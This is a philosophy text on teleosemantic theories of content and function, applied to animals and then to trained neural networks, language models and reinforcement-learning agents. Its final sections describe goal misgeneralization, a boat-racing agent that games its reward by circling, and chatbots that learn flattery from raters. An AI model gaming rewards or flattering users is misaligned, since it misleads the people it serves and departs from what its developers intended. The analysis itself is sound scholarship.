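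Tomorrow may be the easiest of these for a theory based on use. Suppose that Joan takes in her washing in the evening whenever she thinks it will rain the next day, and that she keeps the habit because it has saved her washing in the past. It did so on evenings before a rainy day. As with the bee's dance, one rule covers the whole set of thoughts:

thought on day *d* ↔ rain on day *d* + 1.

Tomorrow's rain has not affected Joan, but rain on many earlier "tomorrows" has, and the rule extends to the next one.

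For the buried phone, Papineau can again say that John builds his desire from concepts that already have contents. Suppose someone has ten concepts of actions and 50 concepts of objects, and can want to do any of the actions to one object near another. That person can have 24,500 different desires (10 × 50 × 49). Selection and learning need not have favoured each desire, as long as they gave contents to the 60 concepts and to the way the concepts combine. But how the concepts combine also needs an explanation, since wanting a phone under a tree is different from wanting a tree under a phone.

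Millikan's answer uses derived functions, which new items get from the mechanisms that produce them. She thinks that people inherit mechanisms for learning to recognise certain sorts of thing, such as faces or species of animal. When one of these mechanisms learns to recognise a particular face, it acquires the purpose of recognising that face, and the resulting concept is about that person whatever else one believes about her. This could explain how Joan can think about her neighbour's new cat. Thoughts about quarks are harder to explain, because nobody recognises quarks by looking at them, and it is not obvious which inherited mechanism would have the purpose of finding them.

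Learning by reward doesn't obviously explain how a concept could be about quarks. A student who writes that a proton contains three quarks gets a mark because the examiner agrees, and she would get it even if the theory were false. Selection among ideas is more promising, since Papineau accepts that selection among inherited cultural traits can create functions. Physicists may have kept the concept of a quark because predictions that relied on it succeeded. That would also reduce the difficulty about quarks being everywhere. The thought that there are quarks nearby is always true and therefore useless, but the thought that a particle contains a strange quark is true only of some particles. It remains to be shown that this history would make the concept about quarks rather than about whatever produces certain readings on a detector.

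One could also build the concept from simpler ones, for example as *the parts that make up protons*. This would be awkward for Millikan, because she denies that the descriptions people associate with a concept determine what it applies to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that no naturalistic theory yet makes clear how we think about quarks, democracy or even carburettors. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only teleosemantics has this difficulty. The case of tomorrow also shows that a content need not have affected anyone's fitness. But Peacocke's challenge will remain until someone explains a concept like *quark* in as much detail as Millikan explains a bee's dance.

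### Do bacteria and plants represent anything?

Burge objected in 2010 that theories of this kind attribute representation too widely. He thinks we should say a creature represents something only if doing so helps explain what it does in a distinctively psychological way. For example, once we know that the local field steers the magnetic bacteria, we seem to learn nothing more about their movement from being told that they represent the way to oxygen-poor sediment.

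Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has representations. Shea's is a little stricter, because it requires a system to produce an outcome in response to more than one kind of input. A plant that closes its flowers in response to changes in both temperature and light would meet this condition, but one that responds only to temperature would not. Many plants and bacteria probably satisfy his whole account.

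Marc Artiga accepts the liberal conclusion. He argues that Burge begs the question by assuming that representation explains nothing in simple organisms, and he also gives a positive argument that it does. In defence, Shea argues that content explains why behaviour succeeds or fails, as with his device on a line, and Papineau makes the same point about when a frog's snap will catch an insect.

This defence works less well for bacteria. If their states represent sediment, we can say that a bar magnet and a move to the southern hemisphere kill them for the same reason, because both make those states false. That pattern is real, but we can describe it equally well without mentioning representation, by saying that the bacteria die when the field no longer leads them to sediment.

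Schulte and Patrick Butlin show that a defender of teleosemantics need not accept such liberal results. In 2015, Schulte adopted Burge's own view that perceptual constancies separate creatures that represent from those that don't. He requires a sensory representation to come from a system with a constancy mechanism, and holds that other representations depend on sensory ones. Toads meet this requirement because they have size constancy, but a magnet that simply lines up with the local field presumably doesn't.

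Butlin thinks a constancy mechanism is unnecessary if the representation has an *active consumer*, in which one process generates the behaviour and a different process coordinates it with conditions in the environment. If cold directly made a plant's petals fold, a single process would do both jobs, so the plant would not be an active consumer. How the test applies to the magnetic bacteria is less clear, because their tails propel them while their magnets turn them, and someone might count these as two processes.

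Neither condition follows from the idea that content depends on selection, so Schulte and Butlin may seem to add them only to avoid Burge's objection. But there is an independent reason for a condition like Schulte's. A toad responds to the same object at many image sizes, and we can describe all these responses at once by mentioning the object's real size. Where a single kind of stimulus always produces the response, we gain much less by mentioning anything beyond the stimulus. This suggests that attributing content becomes gradually more useful as the stimuli become more varied, and there may be no sharp line between creatures that represent and those that don't.

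Both conditions concern how a creature works now, so Swampman would meet them from his first moment. A defender could use one of them to decide which states are representations, and use history only to decide what they represent. But Swampman's states would then be representations that represented nothing in particular, which is about as hard to accept as the claim that he has no thoughts.

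## Can training give an artificial system representations and goals?

Engineers can often record each step of an artificial system's training, repeat the training with one thing changed, and inspect the resulting system. Nobody can go back and check what selection favoured in ancestral frogs. If the right kind of history gives states functions and content, questions about functions and content should be easier to answer for these systems than for frogs. But philosophers disagree about whether training is the right kind of history, and about what it selects for.

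### Two weights and a cat flap

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. A loss function, *L*, measures how badly the network performs, and training changes the weights in small steps to reduce it. The usual method is gradient descent, which replaces each weight *w* with

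w′ = w − η × ∂L/∂w.

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would rise if *w* rose slightly, and η sets the size of the step. The weight goes down if raising it would increase the loss, and up if raising it would reduce the loss.

Suppose that Joan's cat flap contains a network with only two weights. One sensor reads 1 if the animal outside wears a collar, the other reads 1 if it is small, and otherwise they read 0. The network multiplies each reading by its weight and adds the results, and the flap opens if the total is at least 0.5. The total should be 1 for Joan's cat, which is small and has a collar, and 0 for the small fox, which has none. If *L* is half the square of the error, each weight whose sensor reads 1 changes by η × (right total − actual total), and the other stays put. With η at 0.5 and both weights starting at 0, four visits go like this:

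| Visitor | Actual total | Right total | Collar weight afterwards | Size weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fox | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cat | 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Fox | 0.375 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.188 |

If the animals keep taking turns, the collar weight approaches 1 and the size weight approaches 0. If the fox never comes during training, the total for the cat is correct after the cat's first visit, so both weights stay at 0.5 and the flap will let the fox in if it comes later.

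### Is this selection?

Gradient descent is sensitive to effects, because it changes each weight according to the network's output and the weight's part in producing it. But it adjusts a single network rather than selecting among rival variants, as natural selection did with striped and stripeless zebras. The first step also differs from natural selection. Both weights were 0, so neither had yet done anything. The algorithm increased them because it calculated, without trying higher weights, that they *would* have reduced the loss. Millikan's definition requires earlier items that actually had the effect.

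Later training steps fit a selectionist account better. Once the collar weight is near 1, it helps open the flap for the cat. It stays near 1 because of that effect, since training would change it if the totals came out wrong. So its past effects explain why it persists, though not why it first grew, which is roughly what selection explains about stripes. But a similar explanation applies to Boorse's leaking hose, so anyone who denies that the leak has a function must say what is special about learning from feedback.

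Some other methods are closer to natural selection. Evolutionary algorithms make many variants of a network, test them and copy the best. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A finished language model also selects among possible continuations of a text, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes this as vicarious selection, meaning selection that goes on inside a system. But unless someone trains the model on the results, the effects of a word don't make the model more likely to pick it again, so this selection creates no functions by itself.

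The accounts of function give different verdicts on gradient descent:

| Account | Can this training give a weight or inner state a function? |
|---|---|
| Neander, for physiology | No, because the definition requires genes and ancestors |
| Millikan | Not a direct function, unless something copies the item because of what it did, but perhaps a derived one from the training procedure |
| Garson | Only if the weights compete for a common resource |
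| Shea | Yes, if feedback has stabilised an outcome that the system produces robustly |
| Mossio and colleagues | No, because the network does nothing to maintain itself |
| Cummins | Yes, if it contributes to something the network can do, but the training is irrelevant |

Garson's condition is the hardest to apply. If the collar weight had started at 1 and only the cat had come, the size weight would never have grown, because there would have been no error to correct. The weights therefore affect one another's prospects, but calling the error a resource that they use would stretch the word. Shea's theory fits training most easily, and most philosophers who apply teleosemantics to AI rely on something like it.

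### Functions from use

According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, these philosophers have not done enough to justify applying historical functions to AI. ("Etiological" means derived from a causal history.) AI systems are artefacts, so perhaps people's intentions fix the functions of their parts. The proposed alternative is a *deployment function*:

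- A system has the deployment function of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to G by doing F.

Hurshman objected in 2024 that engineers cannot give functions to the parts of an opaque network, because they have no beliefs about what those parts do. The paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals serve that purpose by forming plates.

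The main argument for deployment functions is that they suit researchers in interpretability, who study what goes on inside trained networks and usually want to know why a system succeeds or fails at its present task, whatever its training rewarded. This seems to describe their interests correctly. But deployment functions face the same difficulty that Cummins's account had with diseased hearts, because a component that never contributes anything has no deployment function and so seems unable to malfunction. Like other functions that depend on makers' intentions, they also cannot explain original content. And if two companies use identical copies of a model for different jobs, the same inner state might represent different things in each. That is acceptable for a tool, since a brick can be a doorstop in one house and a bookend in another, but it is odd for an account of what the model itself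 represents.

### Can text connect a model to uranium?

A language model is a network that predicts text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pre-training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the loss is higher the lower the probability it gave the actual next token. The usual measure of loss is −ln P, where P is that probability, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and one of 0.5 gives about 0.69. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of its answers.

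Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token correctly, whether or not the text is true. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that models learn patterns in human language about the world rather than patterns in the world itself. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point in 2020 with an imaginary octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. But it has never encountered a coconut, and intuitively its signals about coconuts mean nothing to it.

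Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models nevertheless have inner states about the world, and they maintain this in the version published in 2026. They take two conditions from theories such as Shea's and Neander's:

1. The state carries information about the thing it represents.
2. A history of selection or learning has given it the function of carrying that information.

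They don't claim that such a model understands anything or is conscious.

For the first condition, they point out that people wrote the text, and what people write depends on what the world is like. The chain from uranium to the model is indirect, but most people who can think about enriched uranium have never been near any. But Williams (2025) notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. Still, a text can carry information about coconuts in general when none is nearby, as a textbook does.

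The second condition is harder to meet, and Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two main ways to meet it. The firmer one is fine-tuning on human preferences. People rank a model's answers by criteria that include factual accuracy, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions serve as rewards for the model. If an inner state persists because it carried information that made answers true, it has the function of carrying that information. A false answer can then involve misrepresentation, even if the model often makes mistakes.

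Coelho Mollo and Millière propose the other route, pre-training alone, more tentatively. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a network with limited capacity will often predict text better by tracking situations than by memorising sentences. Training may therefore favour states that track situations. They expect this only in limited domains, especially games with exact rules. They add that a few examples in a prompt can set up a temporary task, such as matching colour words to numerical colour codes, whose answers depend on what the colours are like.

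Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor enough for a system to have representations. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request into steps for a separate controller, but nobody trains the model on whether the steps succeed, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states represent. In a Brains Blog post about the paper, they contrast SayCan with newer robot systems, whose training favours inner states that help the robot act successfully.

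They also consider a Swampman for language models. Suppose someone sets the weights of an untrained network at random, and by an extraordinary coincidence they match those of a trained model exactly. The two networks will give the same answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that the random one represents anything, because nothing in its history makes some answers successes and others failures. Even a little further training would begin to change this. (An ordinary copy of a trained model is different, since its weights are the way they are because of the original's training.)

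### What Othello-GPT keeps track of

Their main evidence for the second route comes from Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's discs. Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT only on written lists of moves, and it learned to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues later found that certain directions in the network's activity corresponded to whether each square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move, or held an opponent's disc. When they altered the activity to change a disc from the opponent's to the player's own, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

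The second result matters more than the first because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions, a model may not use information robustly, or at all, even if an experimenter can decode it. The alterations show that Othello-GPT uses its record of the board, but not that the record would serve it well in every setting. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map that fitted their predictions included impossible streets, and they performed badly when they had to take detours.

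A selectionist can accept both results. Selection favours what was good enough for past tasks, so a selected system can fail on new ones, as a frog's visual system does when someone offers it lead pellets. But if a network gets most turns right by using many local rules of thumb, it may have no state whose function is to carry information about the city's layout. The evidence for content about the world is therefore much stronger for the Othello board than for Manhattan, which supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's restriction to limited domains.

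The contents of a model's states may not match human concepts. A model might track features that are useful for prediction but have no name in any language. If so, researchers who look inside a model for states about familiar things, such as game boards and cities, may miss most of what it represents.

### The facts or the raters' opinions?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, disputes both routes. It argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of answers. It also argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least in the case of understanding, without states directed at the world.

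A chatbot's states might represent its raters' beliefs rather than the facts. If 70 of 100 raters wrongly prefer "Sydney" to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, training will favour states that lead to "Sydney". When most raters are right, the same process favours true answers, but only because the raters believe them. The facts affect the raters' opinions, much as an insect affects the light that reaches a frog's eye. Neander's means-to-an-end clause picked out the insect, but for a chatbot it seems to pick out the opinions, because matching the facts was a means of matching the opinions that produced the reward.

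One could answer that developers choose careful raters because they want true answers, much as manufacturers design vending machines to accept real quarters. If most raters had been unreliable, the developers would have used others. Truth then helps explain why the training is as it is, but it does so through what the developers want, so the content is no longer independent of their intentions.

A better answer is that not all training depends on opinion. Developers also train models on problems a computer can check, for instance by running a program the model wrote to see whether it works. A wrong belief about whether the program works then doesn't affect the reward. The ICML paper's conclusion seems right about answers that only people judge, but a model's states could still have the function of carrying information about how a program will run.

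Cojocariu (2023) objects for a different reason in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (The article appeared in 2026, in a journal issue dated 2023.) He accepts that training involves real selection, but says that it selects for adequate language. A frog whose visual states mislead it goes hungry, so the frog is tested by the same world it represents. A language model is tested only against text and judgements about text. Its connection to the world comes from the raters, who interact with the world themselves.

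Cojocariu imagines people who settle on Mars and take a language model with them. The settlers' talk soon changes, because "outside" now means a place without air and things weigh less than half what they did. The model keeps suggesting that people step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on new text. He compares it to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

The example shows that the model's states don't adjust themselves to Mars, but they may still have content. Magnetic bacteria moved to the southern hemisphere keep swimming the wrong way, and Millikan would count this as misrepresentation. A map of Earth would also still be about Earth on Mars. Having its standards set by someone else does not seem to prevent a system from having content either. The experimenter decided when the rat's lever would deliver food, yet the rat's state could still come to represent the lamp.

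However, the food benefited the rat, while a reward is only a number that changes a network's weights. This difference matters if functions require a benefit, but not if they require only that something persists because of its effect. García-Valdecasas and Deacon hold that functions require a benefit, so on their view Cojocariu has found an important difference. Shea's account of learning does not obviously require the system to benefit, so it gives the objection less support.

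### If Poland moved its capital

Some researchers hope to avoid these questions by comparing the structure of a model's states with the structure of the world. For example, prompts that mention similar colours tend to produce similar patterns of activity, so the model's states are related to one another much as the colours are. Williams argues that this is not enough, because such correspondences are easy to find. The words "turquoise" and "navy" also occur in similar contexts, so a model might match the structure of colour only because it matches the statistics of colour words, which in turn match the colours.

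Following Shea, Williams requires the model to exploit its correspondence with the world. For this, the model's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its inner states, and the correspondence must help explain why the model succeeds.

There is some evidence for the first. Merullo and colleagues found that when some models answered questions about capitals, one step in their processing added a particular vector, or list of numbers, to the pattern of activity. Taking the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and adding it to the pattern for "China" tended to produce "Beijing". The intervention often made the right city more likely without changing the answer, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. Still, the relation between the patterns for a country and its capital seems to affect what these models do.

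The second condition depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it, and a model goes on answering "Warsaw". The model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but still succeeds if its task is to predict what people are likely to write. Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has. Pre-training rewarded probable words, so "Warsaw" remains a success for a model with no further training. Fine-tuning on human judgements penalised some answers because they were false, so he thinks a fine-tuned model can have the task of giving true answers.

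A model trained only to predict text could still track real capitals as a means of doing so, so Williams proposes an experiment to test what a model tracks. People write "Australia" near "Sydney" more often than near "Canberra", so the pattern of words differs from the pattern of capitals. Researchers could adjust a model's states to match one pattern more closely, then the other, and see which change improves its performance more. They would measure performance by how well a pre-trained model predicts text, and by how many true answers a fine-tuned model gives.

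Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They pushed two models' states away from those corresponding to a city's real latitude and longitude, and the models got worse at naming the city's country. But both models had only been pre-trained, so Williams thinks the experimenters should have measured how probable the answers were as text. Chen and colleagues also didn't test a rival pattern based on words. We therefore don't yet know which correspondence these models exploit, but further experiments could settle it.

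His test has the advantage of giving history and present organisation separate roles. Training determines what counts as success, and experiments on the finished model show which states contribute to it. The ICML paper's challenge then still applies in a narrower form, because for the fine-tuned model one would also have to compare true answers with answers that raters would merely believe.

### Meaning without thoughts

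Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, is unconvinced that fine-tuning gives these models content, because it is a relatively minor part of how developers make them. Large models produced impressive text before anyone fine-tuned them, so he finds it odd that such a small addition should decide whether they have content. This is a weak objection to a historical theory, because on such a theory two systems can perform equally well and still differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière also report that fine-tuning has since become more central to what models can do, which weakens the objection further.

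His objection to pre-training is stronger. A model could learn to predict the sentences of a sophisticated artificial language very well even if none of its words referred to anything, so success at prediction does not seem to require any function that involves the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that real text has patterns because of what it is about, and that a model might exploit this. But they must then show, case by case, that the model does exploit it, as they try to do for Othello.

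Grindrod proposes that a model's sentences can be meaningful even if the model has no thoughts. He supports this with two theories of public language. One, which he adapts from Gareth Evans, holds that some speakers keep a name connected to its bearer by dealing with the bearer directly, while others pick up the name and the information that goes with it. This second way is how people today can refer to Aristotle without having met him. Language models would always be in the second group, dependent on people who deal with things directly.

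The other theory, Millikan's, holds that a form of words survives because using it has served both speakers and hearers. Declarative sentences, for example, have the function of producing true beliefs in hearers. A particular sentence gets its meaning from its descent from earlier uses, so the speaker needs no accompanying thought. If an ant happens to trace a sentence in the sand, the marks lack that descent. A language model reproduces words because of how people used them before, and Grindrod argues that its training has picked up some of the factors that kept those words in use.

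Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach the opposite conclusion, because they hold that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them. They argue that since developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens, any intentions the models had would be intentions to predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call a similar inference the "redescription fallacy", because what training rewarded is not a complete description of what a system can do. The same reasoning would imply that people can intend only to reproduce, since evolution rewarded only reproduction. But avoiding the fallacy doesn't show that a model has the intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye require.

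Grindrod's view seems plausible for the sentences the model produces, which readers understand and act on much as they do other sentences. But we can infer little from it about the model's inner states. A photocopied train timetable is also meaningful because it derives from something a person wrote, but this gives us no reason to think that the photocopier's inner states have content.

### The agent that ran past the coin

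On Papineau's theory, a desire's content is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it. Reinforcement learning looks like a natural source of such desires, because it strengthens whatever led to reward. A system that learns to do whatever brings about a certain result may want that result.

An experiment from 2022 shows how hard it can be to say what training has produced. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an artificial agent on a simple computer game. The agent started on the left of each level and had to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right, which earned it a reward. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. Agents missed the coin less often if it had been somewhere else in even a small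 share of their training levels.

Suppose 1,000 training levels each have a coin at the end. An agent that heads for coins and one that heads for the end of the level will both collect 1,000 rewards, so training doesn't favor either one. If the coin is elsewhere in 20 of the levels, the agent that heads for the end may miss up to 20 rewards, and further training can correct its behavior.

Applied to the reward, Sober's test implies that the agent was selected for reaching the coin rather than the end of the level. If the coins had been removed and the levels otherwise left alone, reaching the end would have earned nothing, whereas reaching the coins would still have earned the reward if they had been moved. The coin therefore caused the agent's success, and the end of the level merely accompanied it. On Papineau's theory, any desire that this training produced was presumably a desire for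 the coin, and the agent that runs past it tries to satisfy that desire in the wrong way.

That description is hard to believe of an agent that passes within reach of a coin without taking it. As with the frog's snap, the behaviour was worthwhile because of one thing, the coin, but guided by another, the layout of the level. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as competently pursuing the wrong goal, which fits its current behaviour better than it fits what the training rewarded.

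A selectionist could also deny that the agent has any desires. On Papineau's account, desires work together with many different beliefs, as Joan's hunger does. If this agent has only a habit of moving right and avoiding danger, none of its states plays that role, so it has no desires, just as the frog's tongue has none.

Looking inside a network can help to decide this. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a related network trained on mazes with a piece of cheese near the top right corner. In larger mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels that tracked where the cheese was, and by altering these they could partly control where the network went. So the network contained states that guided it towards cheese, but it also tended to head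 for the corner. Knowing only that training had rewarded reaching the cheese, and nothing else, would not have revealed this second tendency.

### Is it an agent, and whose goal is it?

Patrick Butlin has done the most to work out what a theory based on functions implies about artificial agents. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he argues that reinforcement learning can produce agents but that supervised learning, in which each output has a right answer, cannot. The cat flap learned the right response to each visitor separately, whereas the agent in the coin game had to learn to jump at one moment because of where the jump would put it later. Butlin thinks that training gives a system goals when it is sensitive, as in the coin game, to how the system's actions change what it will face next. By this standard, a language model that has only learned to predict text is not an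 agent, but one trained with rewards for completing long tasks on a computer may be.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), he distinguishes several forms of agency. Many reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form. He thinks those that use a model of their surroundings to predict where different actions would lead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. This is closer to what Joan does when she wonders whether there is food in the fridge. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for similar planning in language models and conclude that the models' behaviour in games suggests beliefs and desires but is not decisive.

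A goal also needs *directive* content, which specifies what the mechanism that uses the state (its consumer) should do, whereas a belief-like state describes how things are. Butlin's *Directive Content* (2021) points out that the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose an agent assigns 0.8 to jumping and 0.3 to waiting, and then jumps. The numbers might describe how much reward each action will bring, or they might be an instruction to jump. If the agent simply picks the higher number, halving both would not change its choice, so the choice does not depend on their accuracy. But many learning methods also compare such numbers with the rewards that follow and use the difference to correct later estimates, and this use does depend on accuracy. A selectionist could therefore say that the numbers have both kinds of content, because two consumers use them in different ways.

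It remains to ask whether a trained goal belongs to the system or only to the people who trained it. The coin game can't settle this, because the experimenters wanted the agent to reach the coin and the training rewarded exactly that. A theory based on the makers' intentions and one based on training history give the same answer, although the agent does something else. A boat-racing game that OpenAI described in 2016 separates them:

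| | Coin game | Boat race |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers wanted | Reach the coin | Finish the race quickly |
| What the training rewarded | Reaching the coin | Hitting targets along the course |
| What the agent did | Ran to the end of the level | Circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets |

Nobody intended the boat to go round in circles, so circling would be a malfunction if the boat's functions came only from its designers. On a historical account like Shea's, hitting targets was the agent's task because feedback had stabilised that outcome. The designers chose the reward but not the behaviour it would favour, just as the person who arranges a rat's cage may not foresee what the rat will learn.

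It is therefore reasonable to say that the goal was the boat's own, but only in a weak sense, because the boat lost nothing by failing and may have had no state that we could call a desire. The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Developers want helpful answers, but if raters reward flattery even when it is unhelpful, training stabilises flattery, and on the historical account a chatbot that flatters is performing its function.
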